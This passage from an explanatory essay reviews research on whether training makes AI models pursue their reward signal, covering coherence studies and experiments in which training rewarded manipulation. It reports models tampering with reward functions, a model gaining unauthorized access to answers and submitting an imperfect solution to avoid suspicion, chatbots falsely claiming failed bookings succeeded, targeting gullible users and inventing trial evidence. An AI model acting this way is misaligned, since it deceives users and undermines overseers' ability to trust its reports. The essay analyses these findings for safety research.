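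Turner cites Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) as support. The experiment tried to lead a model step by step towards modifying its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, about 1 in 4,000, although the function was plainly open to tampering. A rate many times higher would still be far below his threshold.

The result shows that tampering was rare in that model, but not that it would stay rare if training rewarded it. A behaviour with a probability of 8 in 33,000 has about a 91 per cent chance of occurring at least once in 10,000 episodes, and training could then reinforce a successful attempt. The experiment tested only for tampering. Turner acknowledges that a model could choose its actions to maximize reward without tampering, and that researchers do not know how to test reliably for that motive, since different motives can lead to the same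 behaviour.

Turner's prediction and the fourth premise can both be true, because the premise requires only that a model's goal track the training signal closely enough for the signal to predict its behaviour. The late o3 checkpoint came close to this in the promise experiment without tampering with anything. For a recommender trained on clicks, the worrying behaviour would be changing users' opinions to get real clicks, which doesn't require falsifying the click counter. A complete absence of reward tampering would therefore be little evidence of whether the recommender manipulates people.

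Turner's second prediction is about whether reward optimization, if it appeared, would come from reinforcement learning or from stereotypes about AI in the pretraining text. To show that reinforcement learning was responsible, researchers could reproduce the behaviour in a model trained on no text about AI, show that it persists when those stereotypes are removed, or trace it convincingly to the training process. The o3 results meet none of these conditions. But all four checkpoints had the same pretraining, so the increase between them came from further training, even if that training built on ideas from the pretraining text.

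### Newer models

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models' capabilities and safety, contain related findings from 2026. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. This supports the suspicion that written reasoning leaves out some of what a model represents about its grader.

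Claude Fable 5 provides more direct evidence that such awareness affects behaviour. Its internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, so the representation had been contributing to its score. It is unclear from this result whether the model used the representation to cheat or to understand what a good answer required.

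An incident with Claude Mythos Preview shows that a model can respond to more than its automatic score. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, but deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. It would have submitted the perfect solution if it were optimizing only for the automatic score. It seems to have anticipated a human reviewer, which is still a form of sensitivity to oversight but makes its behaviour harder to predict from the automatic score alone.

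## Do models become more coherent as they become more capable?

If the third premise of the counter-reply is right, more capable models should be more coherent. The growing influence of graders on o3 is not enough to show that they are, because a model could respond more strongly to its grader and still act inconsistently in other ways.

Researchers have tested coherence by asking models to choose between outcomes, giving them the same task many times, and checking whether they keep working towards a goal. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, it might always say it prefers readable code to fast code, yet write a program that works on one attempt and fails on the next.

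### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and presented the two outcomes in both orders. A list of 500 outcomes makes 124,750 pairs, so they used an algorithm to pick the most informative pairs.

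They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), which allows for choices that vary between attempts. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose the better one about 76 per cent of the time. When a model's choices don't fit together, no set of averages and spreads will predict them well. Accuracy on comparisons left out of the fitting therefore serves as a measure of coherence.

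This accuracy rose steadily with model size. Larger models also chose more decisively and produced fewer cycles like the one in the money pump. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. The probability of a cycle was below 1 per cent for the largest models. Their utilities for gambles, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100, also came closer to the average utility of the possible results, as the expected-utility theorem requires.

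These results support the third premise, but the models differed in more than capability. They ranged from small open-weight models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their developers trained them on different data with different methods. The trend therefore cannot show what reinforcement learning contributed. A more knowledgeable model also understands the outcomes better, so it might choose more consistently even if its underlying preferences were the same.

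Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is well above chance if there are many paintings, but the utility function leaves many choices unexplained.

Training can change a model's preferences without making it follow them more closely. After Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, was fine-tuned to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, but the share of open questions on which it chose its own highest-utility option fell from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent.

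Larger models in the study were also less favourable to future changes in their own preferences. This fits the earlier argument that a coherent agent may want to protect its goal from training. But these models only stated a preference, and the researchers do not claim that the models actively resist such changes.

### Rewording, reordering and conflicting rankings

A stable preference should not depend on how someone asks about it. Mazeika and colleagues tested this in GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, reworded them, changed the option labels and placed the questions after long passages about software. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across these versions. Even with a strong correlation, however, small shifts in utility can reverse the preference between two options with similar utilities.

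In some close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to choose option A regardless of the order in which the two outcomes were presented, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose B. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the pattern as a way to express indifference, because the averaged data gave a much better fit. But averaging would also improve the fit if the models habitually chose one letter whenever their preference was weak.

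A 50–50 split could also indicate what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Forced choices alone do not distinguish such a gap from indifference, so greater decisiveness on them is only indirect evidence that a model's preferences are complete.

Other work finds less stability. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that asking moral questions in several phrasings reveals inconsistencies that a single phrasing misses. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries changes with the context in which developers deploy it. This casts doubt on a result in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. That exchange rate may not hold across contexts.

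In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether a single ranking could explain the inconsistencies that remain. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in four wordings and both orders.

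They tested for strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, its rate of choosing A over C should be at least as high as the larger of those two rates. Nearly every combination of model and task violated this condition by more than chance would explain. The violations remained when the researchers analyzed each combination of wording and order separately.

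The test rules out a single ranking with the same amount of noise for every item, but not necessarily the model in *Utility Engineering*, which gives each outcome its own spread. Suppose A, B and C have averages of 2, 1 and 0, and spreads of 4, 0.5 and 0.5. Under the model's formula, A beats B 60 per cent of the time, B beats C 92 per cent of the time, and A beats C only 69 per cent of the time. This violates the condition even though the three outcomes have a single ranking.

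True cycles are harder to explain away. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. A set of averages and spreads can produce this pattern only through sampling error.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several internally consistent rankings, using one or another on each attempt. A mixture of rankings often predicted choices better than a single one. The table shows the effective number of rankings for two pairs of models from the same families. This number is 1 when one ranking accounts for all the choices and 2 when two rankings have equal weight.

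| Task | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 3.6 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Jokes | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| City populations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Half-lives | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

The larger, newer model had clearly fewer rankings in four of the eight comparisons, about the same number in three and more in one. This only weakly supports the third premise, especially since the fitting procedure worked poorly for Qwen 2.5 on moral dilemmas and Qwen 3.6 on half-lives. The factual tasks also show that several rankings need not mean several sets of values, since a model that ranks isotopes differently on different attempts is probably guessing.

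### Stated preferences and effort

Coherent stated preferences matter for incentive analysis only if they affect what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested this by offering models outcomes that they preferred in pairwise choices and measuring the quality of their work. No model reliably produced better work for the outcomes it preferred. The quality of their work did change in response to other cues, so the measure could detect such changes.

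This result shows a limit on what fitted utilities can predict. The museum question only asks a model to say what it would choose, which is close to the task used to fit the utilities. If a model worked harder for a reward it preferred, that would show that the preference also guides its other behaviour. A model can therefore rank outcomes consistently without pursuing the ones it ranks highest.

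The models may still pursue something despite this result. Reinforcement learning scores answers to tasks, and solving a task usually doesn't bring about outcomes the model has stated a preference for. Training could therefore teach a model to pursue high scores consistently without linking its effort to its stated preferences about the world.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Repeated attempts at the same task provide a measure of coherence that does not depend on stated preferences. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, asked whether models fail in the same way each time or in different ways. They split a model's error into two parts:

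error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose a coding model scores 1 for passing a single test and 0 for failing it. If it passes with probability p, its average squared error is 1 − p. Bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherent share of the error, which is variance divided by total error, is p.

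| Probability of passing | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

The model that passes 80 per cent of the time makes a quarter as many errors as the one that passes 20 per cent of the time, but the incoherent share of its error is four times as large. Variance is the same for both, so the share is larger only because bias is lower.

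With several tests, improvement can also lower the incoherent share of error. Suppose a model passes each of nine tests 90 per cent of the time and always fails a tenth. About 43 per cent of its error is incoherent. If it learns to pass the nine tests every time, its total error falls by almost half and the incoherent share drops to zero, because its only remaining error is on the tenth test, which it fails every time. Whether error-incoherence rises with capability therefore depends on which errors a model stops making.

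### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software problems checked by unit tests, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. For the software problems, they measured error with the squared error from the example above. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a similar measure based on the probabilities of the answers.

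On every task, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, which alone could explain this pattern. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Error-incoherence was higher in the longer attempts, although the two groups had similar average scores.

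This comparison controls for question difficulty, but it does not show that longer reasoning makes models lose sight of a goal. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a forum post, proposes that a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, the increase would come from the questions and would appear with any model.

As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on the easiest general-knowledge questions and more incoherent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest was noisy. The researchers grouped the questions by how long the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models still made fewer errors in every group. On the hard questions, their bias fell faster than their variance.

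Hägele and colleagues found a clearer trend in an artificial task. They trained small networks to copy the steps of an algorithm that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

RobertM, a forum writer, objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the small networks missed the target because they lacked ability, so their bias is not evidence about whether they pursued a wrong goal. He also argues that in most of the experiments with language models, errors became less incoherent or stayed the same as models grew. For example, in the Gemma 3 family, incoherence fell on four of five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

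One of the study's researchers replied in the comments on RobertM's post that two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison show a clear increase with intelligence. One is the artificial task, and the other is a survey in which some people ranked animals, organizations and AI models by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. But neither provides much evidence about how trained language models fail, so the mixed results from Qwen3 and Gemma 3 should count for more.

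### Repeating a task and allowing more reasoning

Averaging several attempts made errors less incoherent. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 of o4-mini's answers to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, while bias stayed the same. In the coding example, a model that passes 80 per cent of the time has a variance of 0.16 and a bias² of 0.04. Averaging the scores of 16 attempts reduces the variance to 0.01, which lowers the incoherent share of the error from 80 to 20 per cent.

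Developers can use this method when they are able to compare several answers before acting on one. It is less useful for an agent that sends emails or deletes files, because the agent cannot easily undo its first attempt and try again. Such an agent would have to notice and correct its mistakes as it goes.

Giving models a larger reasoning budget also reduced error-incoherence slightly, except in Claude Sonnet 4. A larger budget gives a model more room to check its work on every attempt. This is compatible with the finding that longer reasoning accompanies more incoherent errors, because that finding compares attempts within the same budget, where an attempt may run unusually long because the model's reasoning has become confused.

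### Variance and the absence of a goal

RobertM's main objection is that the share of a model's error that is incoherent is weak evidence of whether the model has a goal. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is incoherent, but it almost always gets the result it aims for. The model in the table above that passes 99 per cent of the time is similar. Its rare failures are unsystematic, but its successes could still come from pursuing high scores very consistently.

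Varied behaviour can also serve a goal. A commenter on the post notes that in some games the best strategy is to choose at random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability cannot be exploited, even though their moves have high variance.

The measure also depends on which target researchers choose. Suppose the invented recommender, after training on clicks, shows polarizing posts 90 per cent of the time. Researchers can compare its behaviour with what its developers wanted, neutral posts, or with what maximizes clicks.

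| Target | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral, as developers intended | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| Always polarizing, as the click objective favours | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The same behaviour looks like systematic misalignment by one standard and like nearly perfect optimization with random lapses by the other. Hägele and colleagues similarly divide bias into departures from the training objective and flaws in the objective itself. They expect the flaws to account for most of the bias in capable models if the objective is badly specified. They did not test this, because their tasks had clear correct answers and, in their view, no meaningful flaws in the objective.

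Their results are therefore easier to reconcile with the counter-reply than the paper's title suggests. In the forum discussion, one of the researchers wrote that smarter models should act more like optimizers of the outcomes they were trained to achieve. The researchers studied what the remaining failures look like. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues accordingly say that capability is inconsistently related to error-incoherence, and they recommend more attention to reward hacking and badly specified goals.

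The study is still some evidence against one version of the third premise, that when a capable model fails, it is competently pursuing the wrong goal. Such a model should usually fail in the same direction each time, but the models tested did not do so on long tasks. However, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes, so a high value alone does not show that a model has conflicting motives.

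### Keeping to a goal that someone else sets

Coherence can also mean that a model keeps working towards a goal in its instructions. Critics of Hägele and colleagues point out that companies are training models to do this over longer and longer tasks. Small improvements in reliability can make much longer tasks feasible. If a task consists of independent steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, it has an even chance of completing 693.

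The remaining mistakes could still be entirely random at either level, so a model can complete much longer tasks while its failures stay incoherent. Models that detect and correct their mistakes can complete even longer tasks, because a single error no longer makes the whole task fail.

Models have improved greatly on such tasks since these studies. The strongest models in *Utility Engineering* date from 2024, and those in *The Hot Mess of AI* were at the frontier in the summer of 2025. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. METR's tentative estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours. The two studies' results on scale may not hold for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

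A model that completes longer tasks could be more capable, more persistent or both. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities toward a given goal. It tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on tasks that combine several abilities, and found that most were not fully goal-directed.

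Suppose a model finds an error in a record 95 per cent of the time when it checks one record at a time. If it is given 20 faulty records and told to find every error, it should find about 19. If it finds only 12, it has achieved about 63 per cent of what it is capable of. A weaker model that finds 60 per cent of errors would also find 12, but it would be doing as well as it can. An ordinary benchmark of this task would give both models the same score.

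*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent by changing its tasks. The agent did well when the changes left the difficulty the same, and when it had to achieve an intermediate goal first. It did worse on harder tasks, and irrelevant objects that looked like goals could influence it. The first result suggests that the agent was not just repeating actions tied to a particular layout. The influence of irrelevant objects looks more like the context-bound tendencies in Turner's account.

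Comparing models from different companies cannot show whether reinforcement learning makes them more goal-directed, because the models also differ in size, data and earlier training. A better test would use checkpoints from a single training run, as OpenAI and Apollo Research did when they studied beliefs about graders. Researchers would measure the separate abilities and performance on the combined task at each checkpoint. If a later checkpoint still spotted 95 per cent of errors in single records but found 18 of the 20 faulty records instead of 12, training would have increased its goal-directedness and not just its ability.

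## What follows for removing manipulation incentives

A model can manipulate people because training rewarded manipulation, even if it has no consistent preferences or general goal. Developers can try to prevent this by changing what training rewards. Whether the change works depends on how the new objective scores manipulation compared with honest alternatives.

### Three ways to score manipulation

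Whether an objective rewards manipulation depends on the gap between the score of the manipulative behaviour and that of the best honest behaviour in the same situation. A positive gap rewards manipulation, a negative gap penalizes it, and a gap of zero does neither. For the invented recommender, the gap for polarizing posts is 0.10 under the click objective and −0.20 under the redesigned score. If training also penalizes drift from the starting model, with strength β, the optimum multiplies the starting model's odds of manipulation by exp(gap/β). More optimization pressure, meaning a smaller β, therefore makes manipulation more likely if the gap is positive and less likely if it is negative.

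| The objective | Effect of stronger optimization | What best predicts behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for manipulation | Manipulation spreads | The objective, as the counter-reply holds |
| Is indifferent to it | No consistent effect | Earlier habits, as the heuristic-accumulation account holds |
| Penalizes it | Manipulation disappears where training samples it | The objective in training, habits elsewhere |

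Removing an instrumental control incentive on opinion does not determine which of these cases occurs. The redesigned score penalizes polarizing posts only because the original user doesn't like them much.

### Training on user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests an objective that rewards manipulation. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on ratings from simulated users. Some users wanted a chatbot therapist to approve of something harmful, such as drug use or theft. Others asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the users could not see the error. The remaining users wanted advice about a risky action or asked political questions. After each round, the researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples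 and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative ones.

The model had already gone through safety training and began with almost no harmful behaviour, except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds it was encouraging harmful plans and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in similar ways. Limited exploration offered little protection here because random sampling was enough to find the rewarded behaviour. Perhaps slightly more agreeable replies earned slightly better ratings, and training could build on them.

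Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model received a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent and the rest as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored about the same as before training.

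If 2% of users were gameable and the model could not tell users apart, harmful replies would raise its average rating only if the gain with a gameable user were more than 49 times the loss with anyone else. The profile mattered because, with a reliable cue, the model could limit harmful replies to gameable users, and any gain would raise the average.

In one variation, the cue was arbitrary. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the gameable users even faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. In another, the opening messages were identical and the model had to work out the user's type during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with other users.

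In training, the model gave harmful replies mostly where they were rewarded, as incentive analysis predicts. But the experiment can't show whether the model pursued approval or had acquired a habit of encouraging people who like red, because both would get the same ratings. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing the model, without further training, on users who like red but say they want honest advice. The model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question, because in it the model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

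*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) describes a less selective result. A model trained to satisfy a mixed group of users seeking empathy became more willing to endorse everyone's conduct, even when users explicitly asked for the opposite. It could still tell which users were at fault. The same setup could also produce targeting like that in the 2024 experiment, but the general shift was the default. If users who asked for criticism would have rated criticism higher, an optimal policy would have made an exception for them. The general shift therefore looks more like a habit that the average user reinforced than like optimization of each user's rating.

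### What the safeguards changed

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harmful behaviour. The first was to mix general safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up to 75 per cent of the data, they reduced the harm only slightly, although they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The model could satisfy both kinds of training by behaving well on the safety examples and badly with the simulated users.

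The second safeguard used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. Training then neither rewards nor penalizes the harm that the filter catches, but it still rewards any harm that the filter misses. In the booking task, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed much of this, even though its instructions explained that users could not see the error. Incentive analysis predicts this change, because admitting the error still lost approval and dissuading the user did not.

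The therapy task gives more support to the heuristic-accumulation account. The filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. Training on acceptable examples also produced an unacceptable tendency in the earlier experiment with honest coding answers. The researchers also tried using the removed conversations as negative examples, which penalizes the model for them instead of ignoring them. No version of the filter worked best in every task.

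### Training for persuasion

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded persuasion directly in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. Their models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Another language model played the juror and reported its probability of conviction after each of three arguments. The reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so an automatic judge could look for claims the prosecutor had invented.

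With a sceptical juror who started at 10 per cent, 100 training steps increased the average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger one, out of a possible 90. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. With a neutral juror who started at 50 per cent, 73 per cent of trials contained false information after training, compared with nearly all trials with the sceptical juror. Inventing evidence seems to have been more useful when honest argument was less likely to succeed.

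Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 trials to find out which strategies the reward favoured, adjusting for the model, the prompt and the strength of the case. False information, misrepresentation and coercive appeals were among the strategies most strongly associated with conviction, but logical argument was also associated with it. These associations do not prove that the strategies changed the juror's mind, but they are consistent with an objective that rewards both honest and dishonest persuasion. Under such an objective, training may strengthen whichever the model finds more easily.

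The models may have fabricated more without becoming more deliberately deceptive. Wei and colleagues asked them whether their own invented claims were true. Later checkpoints were worse than earlier ones at recognizing the same false claims, and the models made more mistakes when they had to answer in the middle of a trial. Training may have reinforced a habit of making convenient claims without checking them. The models also invented more facts when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do. The policy clearly approached the maximum reward, but the results don't establish whether a general aim to persuade or a habit of fabrication carried over to the new tasks.

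*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied competition for simulated customers, voters and social media users. In its simpler method, the model learned to imitate whichever of two versions of a message most of the audience preferred. The table shows how far the trained model's win rate against the original exceeded 50%, alongside the share of the trained model's messages that contained false or misleading claims.

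| Model and task | Win rate above 50% | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.08 points | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, elections | 2.41 points | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Qwen, social media | 5.44 points | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Llama, sales | 6.26 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, elections | 4.16 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Llama, social media | 2.82 points | 7.78% | 6.64% |

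El and Zou conclude that models become less honest as they compete more successfully, and misleading claims did increase in five of these six cases. But the increases were only loosely related to the gains in audience approval. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in win rate, which suggests that it picked up the habit by imitation. Llama improved most in sales, where misleading claims hardly increased, and its social media posts became more accurate. The experiment therefore does not show, in general, whether the audience rewarded the misleading claims themselves. In a separate test, real people preferred product descriptions from the Llama model trained with El and Zou's second method in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons, so at least some of the improvement was not specific to simulated customers.

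### Persuading real people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion in conversations between language models and 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. The study compared two ways of making open-weight Llama models more persuasive. The first fine-tuned the model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The second left the model's parameters unchanged, generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a reward model predicted would be most persuasive.

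| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points, not significant | +4.89 points |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Newer version of GPT-4o compared with an older one | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

Choosing among replies is a clear case of optimizing an objective, because the search did not change the model's learned tendencies. The optimization pressure was also fairly light, since picking the best of 12 replies can make any particular reply at most 12 times as likely. Training the model to imitate successful behaviour did not reproduce the success. The comparison between the GPT-4o versions does not show what caused the change, because OpenAI has not disclosed how their training differed.

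The lower accuracy may have been a by-product. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and the reward model's choices contained about one more claim per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. An objective can therefore increase falsehood without rewarding it directly, by rewarding something that tends to accompany it, and a developer who looked only for a reward for lying would miss this.

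Optimizing a policy to change people's opinions may have little extra effect on what they do. In experiments with 14,779 people, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes correlated with its effects on actions such as signing petitions. Removing the reward for changing opinions might therefore not stop a system from influencing actions.

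### Path-specific objectives

Filters and penalties require someone to recognize manipulation. A path-specific objective instead scores an action without counting certain effects. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, designed the method for "delicate" parts of the environment, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to exploit deliberately, such as a user's political opinions. Developers would struggle to specify which opinions users should have, so they can instead try to remove any reward for changing them.

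Let Z be the delicate variable, a the action and ā a default action. The objective scores a by the utility

U(a, Z_ā),

where Z develops as it would have under the default and everything else responds to the actual action. If the recommender's default is to show neutral posts, polarizing posts receive the 0.80 clicks they would get from users whose opinions had not shifted. The frozen model of user preferences in the original redesign is a special case, which holds Z at its starting value.

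Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns 1 by taking a long path and 10 by taking a short one, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. The path-specific objective evaluates the short path as if the person were still in the way, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent can still take the short path.

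However, the payoffs in this example do not penalize pushing. Unless delay lowers the score, an agent that pushes the person and then takes the long path also scores 1. The agent no longer has an incentive to push, but one that already had a habit of pushing would score just as well if it kept pushing.

The method also depends on a correct causal model. Developers must decide which variables matter and how they affect one another. If they include opinions but leave out mood, the recommender can still earn clicks by making users angry. Developers must also be able to observe the delicate variable at least partly, which is hard when the variable is a belief. Experiments alone generally cannot identify the score for effects that unfold over several steps, because nobody can observe how the same user's opinions would have developed under the default. Developers have to simulate that development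 or add assumptions.

The choice of default also matters. Suppose the recommender's developers used their existing feed as the default, and it already showed polarizing posts. The objective would then be calculated as if opinions had shifted by the second round, whatever the recommender did. Polarizing posts would score 1.10 and neutral posts 1.00, so the recommender would polarize its users even though it had no incentive to change their opinions.

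Finally, the delicate variable must be stable, meaning that influence without an incentive behind it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed users the same topics.

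### Small errors under strong optimization

The counter-reply also creates a problem for incentive design. If more training brings policies closer to the optimum of their objective, it does so even when the redesigned objective is flawed. Suppose the redesigned objective mistakenly scores one kind of manipulative post 0.05 above the best honest post, half the gap under the click objective. The table shows how often the optimal policy would choose the manipulative post if the starting model did so 0.1 per cent of the time.

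| β | Original gap of 0.10 | Error of 0.05 | Error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 13% | 0.3% |
| 0.005 | practically 100% | 96% | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 96% |

At β = 0.01, the redesign reduces manipulation from 96 to 13 per cent. Doubling the pressure, to β = 0.005, brings it back to 96 per cent. The rate of manipulation depends only on the ratio of the gap to β, so an objective with a tenth of the error produces the same rate at just ten times the pressure.

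A penalty provides a margin for error. Since polarizing posts score 0.20 less than neutral ones under the redesigned objective, the click model would have to overrate them by more than 0.20 before they became the better choice. An indifferent objective has no such margin, so any error that favours manipulative posts makes them the better choice. But a recommender that can write its own posts has many options, and optimization will favour those that the click model overrates most. Even without that error, some of them may score much closer to the best honest post than polarizing posts do.

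People probably can't rely for long on AI being bad at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 percentage points in an experiment with donations. The experiment measured how well existing models persuade when asked, not whether training makes them persuade unprompted.

### Shaping dispositions

Critics of incentive analysis can therefore argue that developers should shape the model's dispositions instead of relying on a perfect objective. When the objective neither rewards nor penalizes manipulation, the model's dispositions determine whether it manipulates. They also matter after release, when the model encounters situations that training did not cover.

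Earlier training that makes manipulation rare can help even when the objective is flawed. With an error of 0.05 and β = 0.005, reducing the starting rate of manipulation from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the optimal rate from 96 to about 2 per cent. Training is also less likely to sample such a rare behaviour and reinforce it. A model that cares about honesty might avoid trying manipulative replies, much as Turner's robot avoids its reward button.

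Inoculation prompting is one way to influence what a model learns from a flawed reward. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes another, in which labels in the training prompts indicate how the answers will be evaluated. The model is meant to associate the weaker feedback it gets in training with a label for weaker oversight, and to behave better when a label indicates stronger oversight. The evidence so far is two small proof-of-concept experiments.

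To know whether any of this works, developers need to measure how often a model tries to manipulate people separately from how well it succeeds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes a model's propensity to use manipulative tactics from the effect of those tactics on people. A model might often try to frighten users into a decision and rarely succeed. An evaluation that measured only whether people changed their minds would miss that tendency, which later training could make more effective.

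### Why the objective matters more as training grows

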